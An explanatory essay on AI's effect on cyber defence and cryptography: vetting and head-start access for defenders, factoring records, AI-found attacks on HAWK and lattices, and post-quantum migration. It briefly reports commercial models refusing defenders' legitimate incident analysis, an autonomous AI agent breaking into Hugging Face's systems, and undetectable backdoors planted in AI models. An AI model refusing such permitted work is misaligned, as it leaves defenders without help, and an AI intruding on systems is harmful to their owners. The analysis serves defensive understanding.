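Public advice is the source of the conflict, so an obvious remedy is to give up the third condition and advise only defenders. Mattsson and colleagues suggest that an AI could ask questions that a real victim can answer more easily than an impostor, such as what the coworker has already said. It could also look at the user's past requests or how long the user takes to answer. These checks work only if pretending is difficult or not worth the effort. But an attacker can invent a story, possibly with another AI's help, or behave well for months to get one valuable answer.

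Vetting users before they get access allows stronger checks. Suppose 990 defenders and 10 attackers apply, and the vetting accepts 95% of defenders and 10% of attackers. On average, it admits about 940 defenders and one attacker. If the attackers' chances are independent, there is a 65% probability that at least one gets in, and one may be enough if attackers share what they learn. Vetting is therefore more useful for help that users need repeatedly than for a secret that someone can copy once.

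The AI could also encrypt its advice so that everyone can see the message but only the defender's key can unlock it. This protects the advice in transit, but the AI still has to know which key belongs to a defender.

Another remedy is to weaken the advice for everyone, for example by adding random errors. Honest users would then get worse advice too, and developers who compete for customers have little reason to accept that. Mattsson and colleagues add that deliberately poor answers could amount to a kind of manipulation. Weaker advice also makes sense only if the errors hurt attackers more than defenders, and the theorem doesn't establish whether they do.

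### Giving defenders a head start

AI companies already vet users who want help with cybersecurity. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for vetted security teams, while its generally available models block most cybersecurity work. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber has a similar aim. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes it as a compromise between access for a small closed group and general release, with thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen defences before advanced attack capabilities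 spread.

Landolt and colleagues modelled how long such a head start should last. In their game, an attacker has to find a flaw and turn it into a working attack. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and release it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. Each attempt at a step takes a week and succeeds with a certain probability. With Mythos Preview, for example, the attacker has a 31% chance each week of finding the flaw and then a 26% chance each week of building the attack, so it needs $1/0.31 + 1/0.26$, or about seven weeks on average. The same calculation for other models gives:

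| AI model | Attacker's average time to a working attack | Defender's average time to release a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both use GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Both use Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Both use Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Attacker uses Opus 4.6, defender uses Mythos Preview | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

When both sides get better models, both speed up, but the attacker overtakes the defender. Giving the newest model only to the defender puts the defender ahead again. In the full game, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely changed the defender's overall result. Giving the defender a head start with Mythos Preview lowered the frequency to about 0.27. For a game with two flaws, the best head start was 24 weeks.

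The direction of this result is more reliable than the number of days. A panel of GPT-5.1 personas estimated the weekly probabilities from benchmark results. Landolt and colleagues varied these estimates within the panel's range of disagreement, and some head start was best in 80% to 95% of cases for each new model. The typical length of the head start was only 12 weeks with one flaw instead of two. The length also depends on the cost of delaying a release, for which they had no public data.

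Their model also assumes that attackers can't get the new model, or an equally good one, during the head start. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, drops this assumption and points out that a restriction delays only those who have no substitute. A head start works if defenders put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the model's public release. If the waiting times follow exponential distributions, the probability of this is

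$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the defenders' deployment rate per year, $\lambda$ is the rate at which attackers find substitutes and $\tau$ is the length of the head start in years. Suppose defenders need six months on average and the head start lasts 168 days. If attackers need about a year to find a substitute, the chance of success is 50%. If they need four months, it is 36%.

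No one has measured these rates. The closest evidence in Commey's paper is a July 2026 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cybersecurity tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Attackers may need more time than that to put a downloaded model to use, or less if they can steal or buy access to a closed one.

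A restriction may hurt only defenders if attackers already have a substitute. More than 100 cybersecurity experts made this argument in June 2026, after the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models and the company disabled them for all customers. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) quotes their letter, in which they wrote that the Mythos models are "not uniquely good at these tasks". This corresponds in practice to the case where DET equals P, in which the attacker doesn't need the AI's advice and withholding it protects no one.

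### What defenders have done with early access

Early access has helped some defenders. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before the model's public release, about ten times as many as it found with Opus 4.6. Mozilla maintains Firefox itself and has the staff to repair it, while many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers.

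VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings that Anthropic had reported by November, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. The count may miss some unmarked repairs, but these probably don't explain such a large gap. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, although finding flaws was easier than ever.

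In the model by Landolt and colleagues, the defender's speed at writing and testing patches affects the outcome more than any other capability. If maintainers can't keep up with the reports, a longer head start mostly gives them a longer list of known flaws, which would be valuable to an attacker who stole it.

A patch may also fail to stop the next attack. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models in five software environments that were not public, so the models could not have seen the answers in training. The models scored higher at repair than at attack in two environments and lower in three. After a repair stopped the first attack, another attack succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals, or about 18%. The intervals overlapped in what they tested, so 18% isn't a failure rate for patches in general, but the result is a reason not to assume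 that a released patch closes the flaw.

Restrictions can also block the people they are meant to help. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Commey reports that the company's response team asked commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the agent. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands, and the models' safeguards treated the request as an attack. The team finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model run on its own computers. Hugging Face still recommended keeping the safeguards on commercial models, but advised defenders to have a vetted model of their own ready before an emergency.

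## Defences that depend on a problem staying hard

A port authority wants its scheduling problem to be easy to solve, but its encryption has to rely on a hard problem. Anyone can record the encrypted patrol plan it sends to its boats, so the plan stays secret only if working out the key takes too long. A better algorithm for the problem behind the encryption would help smugglers, and AI models found several such algorithms in 2026.

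### Secrecy without a hard problem

One cipher, the one-time pad, depends on no computational assumption. The sender and receiver share a list of random numbers from 0 to 25 and move each letter of the message that many places along the alphabet, going back to A after Z. If the message is SAIL and the numbers are 5, 20, 3 and 9, the sender transmits XULU. A smuggler who tries other numbers gets other messages:

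| Numbers on the pad | Meaning of XULU |
|---|---|
| 5, 20, 3, 9 | SAIL |
| 5, 1, 11, 22 | STAY |
| 1, 20, 3, 1 | WAIT |

For every four-letter message, exactly one list of numbers would encrypt it as XULU, and all lists are equally likely. The smuggler therefore learns nothing from XULU except the length of the message, however fast their computer is. Claude Shannon published a proof of this in 1949 and showed that any cipher with perfect secrecy needs a key at least as long as the message.

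The two sides must share the pad securely in advance and never reuse any part of it. A courier could hand a patrol boat a terabyte of random numbers, enough for a megabyte of messages a day for 2,700 years, but a web browser can't arrange this with every shop. The pad also doesn't prevent tampering. A smuggler who guesses that the message is SAIL can change the letters in transit so that the boat reads STAY, so the authority needs a separate method to detect changes.

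Ordinary encryption uses a short key instead, often of 128 bits. A machine that tried $10^{18}$ keys a second would need 11 trillion years to try them all. The cipher is safe only if no one finds a much faster way to break it.

### Why NP-hardness is not enough

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, but a cipher creates a new instance for every key, and nearly all of these instances have to be hard. Whoever creates an instance also has to know its answer, and meeting both requirements is difficult.

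Suppose a designer hides a secret in a 3-SAT instance by choosing which of 100 ships sail and then writing random conditions that this choice meets. There are eight ways to write a condition on three given ships, and the designer must leave out the one that the hidden answer fails. In the other seven, the requirement for any one ship agrees with the hidden answer four times and disagrees three times. With 100,000 conditions, each ship appears about 3,000 times, and about 1,714 of those appearances agree with the hidden answer. Anyone can then find the secret by counting whether each ship appears more often as sailing or as staying, even though 3-SAT is NP-complete.

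A real cipher, designed by Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman in 1978, failed for a related reason. It was based on Subset Sum, which is also NP-complete, but its keys were disguised versions of an easy special case. In 1982, Adi Shamir found a polynomial-time attack on the cipher that didn't make Subset Sum any easier in the worst case.

Cryptographers instead need a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse on random inputs. A function $f$ is one-way if, for every polynomial-time method $A$ and every power $c$,

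$$\Pr\big[f(A(f(x))) = f(x)\big] < \frac{1}{n^{c}}$$

once $n$ is large enough, where $x$ is a random input of $n$ bits. $A$ sees only $f(x)$ and succeeds if it finds any input that gives the same result. Multiplying two large random primes is a likely example, because computers can multiply them instantly but no one knows a fast way to recover them from the product.

Public-key encryption needs a shortcut as well. Anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of a matching secret can decrypt it. In RSA, introduced in 1977, the shortcut is knowing the prime factors of a published number. Suppose the port authority picks the primes 5 and 11 and publishes their product, 55. To send it the number 7, a boat calculates $7^3 = 343$, divides by 55 and transmits the remainder, 13. The authority knows the primes, so it can calculate $(5-1) \times (11-1) = 40$ and find 27,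 which leaves a remainder of 1 when tripled and divided by 40. It then decrypts the message by dividing $13^{27}$ by 55, which leaves a remainder of 7. An eavesdropper who could factor 55 could do the same, so real keys use primes with hundreds of digits.

Factoring is probably not NP-hard, because if it were, NP would equal co-NP. A proof that P differs from NP therefore wouldn't show that RSA is safe.

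### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In 1995, Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds that fit what researchers could prove. No one knows which of them is real.

| World | How hard problems behave | What cryptography is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Every problem in NP is easy | Little beyond methods like the one-time pad |
| Heuristica | Hard instances exist but are hard to find | Little beyond methods like the one-time pad |
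| Pessiland | Hard instances are easy to create, but not together with their answers | Little beyond methods like the one-time pad |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption doesn't | Encryption with a shared key, and digital signatures |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Strangers can also agree on a key over an open line |

A proof that P differs from NP would rule out only Algorithmica. Most cryptographers hope that the real world is Cryptomania, because web browsers rely on public-key methods to agree on keys with sites they have never contacted before. In Minicrypt, a port authority could still encrypt messages to its boats with keys it had handed over in person.

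A problem's hardness can also protect attackers. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant some flaws in AI models that no efficient method can detect.

### Two factoring records in September

In 1991, RSA Laboratories published a list of numbers, each the product of two primes, and challenged people to factor them. No one has set a new record since 2020, when researchers factored RSA-250, which has 250 digits. That calculation took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on one processor core.

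On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit factor of RSA-260. Anyone can check it with a single division. In *What's the tech behind the record-breaking RSA-260 crack?*, Hall quotes Emmanuel Thomé, who helped factor RSA-250, as expecting RSA-260 to take about three times as much computation. Another Cognition engineer suggested the work might have taken seven months. Lu has not explained his method, and reports conflict on whether he used AI.

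Sixteen days after RSA-260 was factored, Stephen Weis factored RSA-896, a number with 896 binary digits (270 decimal digits). *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) credits Claude and lists both factors but gives no cost. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Weis is a researcher at Anthropic and used idle graphics processors.

Neither record needs new mathematics to explain it. The best published method for factoring a large number $N$ takes roughly

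$$e^{1.923\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}}$$

steps, which gives these estimates:

| Number to factor | Decimal digits | Work compared with RSA-250 |
|---|---|---|
| RSA-260 | 260 | 3 times |
| RSA-896 | 270 | 7 times |
| 1024-bit key | about 309 | 200 times |
| 2048-bit key | about 617 | 230 billion times |

Someone with many graphics processors and an AI system to manage them could plausibly do seven times the work of a 2020 calculation. A billion processor cores would need about 600,000 years to break a 2048-bit key, the usual minimum today, by the same estimate.

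Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found methods that take fewer resources to forge signatures with 1024-bit RSA keys and to factor the keys (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. US government standards ruled out 1024-bit keys for new signatures after 2013, so the result mainly affects old equipment that no one has replaced.

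### An attack on a candidate standard

All of these RSA attacks run on ordinary computers. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could factor numbers in polynomial time, and the same approach would break elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main public-key method. No such machine exists yet. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been choosing replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, that ordinary computers can run and quantum computers should be unable to break.

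HAWK was a candidate for a new signature standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The search took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work of an attack. Halving the number of bits therefore cuts the work by far more than half. For a scheme with 128 bits of strength, it would reduce the work from $2^{128}$ steps to $2^{64}$, which a machine doing $10^{18}$ steps a second could finish in 18 seconds. The $100,000 was the cost of discovering the attack, not of running it against a key.

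An AI model found the weakness before anyone had deployed HAWK. But it took less than three days to find what specialists had missed in two years of review, which makes a similar period of review weaker evidence that other new schemes are secure. Researchers have also broken schemes without AI. In 2022, they broke two other post-quantum candidates, Rainbow and SIKE, on ordinary computers.

### The lattice attack of 30 November

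NIST's main post-quantum standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both rely on the difficulty of recovering secret numbers from equations with small errors. This is a problem about lattices, which here are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

Suppose the secret numbers are 3 and 5, and only remainders after division by 17 count. One equation might use the multipliers 4 and 2. This gives $4 \times 3 + 2 \times 5 = 22$, which leaves a remainder of 5. A random error of 1 is then added, so the published result is 6. A computer can try all 289 pairs for two unknowns, but the smallest version of ML-KEM has 512 unknowns, which is too many to try every combination. The school method of adding and subtracting equations to eliminate unknowns also fails, because it combines the errors until they hide the answer.

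ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices to save space and time. In these lattices, one row of 256 multipliers determines the next 255 rows by a fixed pattern. The smallest version of ML-KEM has an 800-byte public key, compared with 9,616 bytes for the smallest version of FrodoKEM, which uses unstructured lattices.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on problems of the structured kind, which unreleased Claude models had found. If $n$ is the size of each structured block and the number of blocks, called the rank, is fixed, the attack takes

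$$n^{O(\log n)}$$

steps. Cryptographers had believed that the work grew exponentially with $n$. If an attack took $2^{128}$ steps at one size and its exponent grew in proportion to $n$, doubling $n$ would raise the work to $2^{256}$. A cost of $n^{\log_2 n}$ grows much more slowly, from $2^{64}$ at $n = 256$ to $2^{81}$ at $n = 512$.

The new attack needs far more operations than those last figures suggest, because the $O$ hides a constant factor in the exponent. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) puts the number for the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA far above $2^{1000}$ quantum operations. At $n = 256$, that means a hidden factor of more than 15, ignoring smaller terms. Older attacks need vastly fewer operations, and even those are impractical. Like the algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time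 Hypothesis, the new attack beats older methods only on much larger inputs.

The standards' designers also strengthen them by increasing the number of blocks while keeping $n$ at 256. The formula doesn't directly address this change, which makes Anthropic's attack require more computation too.

In *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, Otto (2026) describes the review group as a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry. Anthropic had sent drafts to some of them and to the US government two weeks before publication. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Three accompanying papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. Anthropic is now somewhat less confident in the long-term security of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and the review group expects someone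 to improve the attack soon.

### The undisclosed weaknesses

Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. The new reason it gave was that AI companies had privately reported discoveries that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (release reproduced in part in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The NSA called these discoveries, together with quantum computing, a significant threat. On the same day, it joined two other US government bodies in saying that the advances did not "present an immediate and widespread threat" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

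On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Public knowledge of these weaknesses was still limited on 6 December:

| Question | What is public |
|---|---|
| Are the weaknesses real? | Yes. The technical chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid |
| Where are they? | In the mathematics behind some cryptography in current use |
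| Do they affect NIST's post-quantum standards? | No, and they are unrelated to the lattice papers |
| Which algorithms are affected? | Withheld |
| How much weaker are they? | Withheld |
| How do the attacks work, and when exactly did the companies find them? | Withheld |

Constantin (2026) reports the British confirmation in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) notes that the weaknesses might only undermine some mathematical assumptions or might break the affected standards completely.

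Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably much weaker than people thought. The NSA had told organisations to look for uses of certain algorithms, including every elliptic curve except two larger ones, P-384 and P-521, but it still accepted RSA as a stopgap. The quantum threat alone wouldn't explain this choice, because a quantum computer would break RSA and the larger curves too.

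The list is weaker evidence than it looks. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, notes that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each type, so leaving one out doesn't mean it is insecure. int08h (2026), in *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*, quotes a similar objection from the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, that the NSA dropped P-256, the most widely used curve of its kind, a decade ago. But int08h also gives evidence for Valsorda's side: the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, and on 15 March 2027 Google's Chrome browser is due to stop trusting the P-256 keys of organisations that vouch for websites.

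To a cryptographer, "broken" means only that an attack takes less work than the designers intended. In *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, Cook (2026) analyses the most specific of these rumours, an unconfirmed report of a faster attack on elliptic curves. The best public attack on a curve with $N$-bit keys takes about $2^{N/2}$ steps, and the rumoured one would take $2^{N/3}$. That would reduce the strength of a 256-bit curve from 128 bits to about 85 and make an attack about seven trillion times easier. Cook estimates that the attack would still cost between $10 million and $1 billion in energy, which few organisations could afford to spend on breaking one key. The danger would be much greater if one such calculation could unlock many keys.

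The head of the internet company Cloudflare, whom the US government had briefed, advised people to assume that anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves is affected. A port authority can decide whether to migrate without knowing who is right about the details, because a quantum computer would threaten both methods, but it still needs to know how quickly to migrate.

### How long a problem has to stay hard

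Suppose the port authority sends its headquarters the names of informants, who would be in danger for ten years if a smuggling ring learned them. Replacing the encryption will take three years. A name sent on the last day of the old system has to stay secret for another ten years, so the old problem has to stay hard for 13 years from today. In general, the time needed is

$$\text{secrecy period} + \text{migration time}.$$

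The ring can record the messages now and wait for a better attack. How much it learns depends on when that attack becomes practical:

| Attack becomes practical | Names from the three-year migration that it exposes too early |
|---|---|
| Within 10 years | All of them |
| After 11 years | Those sent in the last two years of the migration |
| After 12 years | Those sent in the last year |
| After 13 years | None |

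If the authority finished in one year instead of three, it would need the old problem to stay hard for only 11 years. The authority can't protect messages the ring has already recorded, so it should start with its longest-lasting secrets. Concern about such recordings was one reason for the June 2026 executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, which moved the deadline for US federal agencies from 2035 to 2030. A ten-year secret sent just before the deadline is therefore safe if the old problem stays hard until 2040, instead of 2045. Google aims to finish in 2029, while Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their migrations up from several years away to the first half of 2027.

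A forged signature on an order to a patrol boat is useful only while the boat still accepts the old key, so the problem behind the signature has to stay hard for the three years of the migration, not for 13. But Sabin (2026) notes in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that some equipment can't change its cryptography at all. If the authority buys a crane that will accept software updates signed with one fixed method for 25 years, that method has to stay secure for all 25. New purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027.

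Migration also starts a new period of dependence. After the switch, every ten-year secret depends on the new problem staying hard for ten years.

### Hybrids, replaceable schemes and different foundations

The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends continuing the migration despite the lattice attack. This is good advice because a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves with far fewer operations than Anthropic's attack needs against ML-KEM. The group also suggests using the highest security level each application can support, which gives some protection if attacks improve gradually but little if someone finds a fast attack.

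Hybrids are a better defence against a sudden failure. In a hybrid key exchange, the two sides create one secret with ML-KEM and another with an older method such as an elliptic curve, then mix both into a single key. An attacker has to break both methods to read the message. If each has a 5% chance of failing within ten years and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. But if a single advance in mathematics has a 2% chance of breaking both, the chance that both fail is at least 2%.

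The most common hybrid today combines ML-KEM with a 256-bit elliptic curve. If Valsorda is right about those curves, most of the hybrid's protection comes from ML-KEM, though the hybrid is at least as strong as the better of its two parts. The NSA has accepted this hybrid despite its earlier advice, and he sees that as a sign of urgency. For a secret that must stay safe after quantum computers arrive, the authority should combine two post-quantum schemes based on different hard problems.

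The recommendation to diversify matters most here because ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use structured lattices, so one breakthrough could damage both key exchange and signatures. NIST has chosen HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, as a backup for key exchange. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, favours hash functions, which turn any data into a short, random-looking fingerprint. He argues that they contain fewer patterns for an AI model to exploit. He heads a company whose products use hash functions, but the new attack gives his argument some support because it works only on structured lattices.

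A simple signature can be built from a hash function alone. Before a patrol, the boat chooses two long random numbers, one for "yes" and one for "no", and publishes their fingerprints. To answer "yes" later, it reveals the "yes" number, and anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint. To forge a "no", a smuggler would need to find a number that matches the "no" fingerprint. Each pair of numbers works only once, but larger versions can sign many long messages, and NIST has standardised one. However, no one knows how to build public-key encryption from hash functions alone, so they can't replace ML-KEM.

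Less efficient and less familiar schemes have drawbacks too. FrodoKEM's public keys are 12 times as large as ML-KEM's, which could be a problem for a small sensor on a buoy. The failures of HAWK, Rainbow and SIKE also show that a new foundation can be worse than the old one. If engineers combine the schemes correctly, hybrids limit this risk because a weak scheme doesn't make the strong one easier to break.

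The group's advice to make schemes replaceable is often called crypto agility, which NIST defines as the capabilities needed to replace algorithms while preserving security and ongoing operations. Crypto agility shortens the migration time in the calculation above, perhaps from three years to a few weeks. It doesn't protect messages that someone has already recorded, and it can create a new weakness. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could make many web servers use deliberately weakened ciphers from the 1990s, which the servers still supported. The authority therefore has to remove old schemes as well as add new ones.

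### Whether AI companies should look for weaknesses

AI companies could avoid discovering dangerous attacks by not looking for them. int08h quotes a report in The Information that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography, including factoring and lattice problems, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

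In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI defend the search by arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, that people can trust a system more after it survives attempts to break it, and that other countries' laboratories are also making progress. Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) supports caution about publishing an attack but not slowing down research. Goldwasser won a Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

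The disagreement depends largely on how soon someone else would find the same weakness. Suppose a discovery persuades everyone to migrate in three years instead of nine, but has a 10% chance of leaking before they finish. If a rival's waiting time follows an exponential distribution, the chance that the migration finishes before any attacker has the weakness is:

| Average time for a rival to find it | If the company searches | If it doesn't |
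|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 49% | 17% |
| 50 years | 85% | 84% |
| 200 years | 89% | 96% |

With these invented numbers, searching is better if a rival would take less than about 57 years on average. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other. This suggests that anyone with similar models would take much less time, although the companies haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses.

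The calculation also assumes that the discovery speeds up the migration. An opponent of the search could argue that quantum computers already gave everyone a reason to migrate and that governments could have set earlier deadlines without the discovery. But the two companies had planned to spend several years on their own migrations until they found the weaknesses.

A discovery is hard to keep secret. The NSA had to tell organisations which algorithms to check, and Valsorda used its list the same day to infer where the weakness might be. An attacker can make the same inference and search there. The companies have restricted access to their findings and are adding safeguards so that their models won't help develop attacks on widely used cryptography, but these measures don't affect a rival with its own model.

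The review group also asks AI companies to publish their failed attacks, including what they tried, which systems they could not break and how much effort they made. These reports would be useful because confidence in every public-key scheme comes from failed attacks. If a company reported that it had spent $10 million attacking a scheme with its best model and found nothing, the port authority would have a better reason to trust the scheme than a review period with no record of how hard anyone had tried, though the report would not prove that the scheme is secure.
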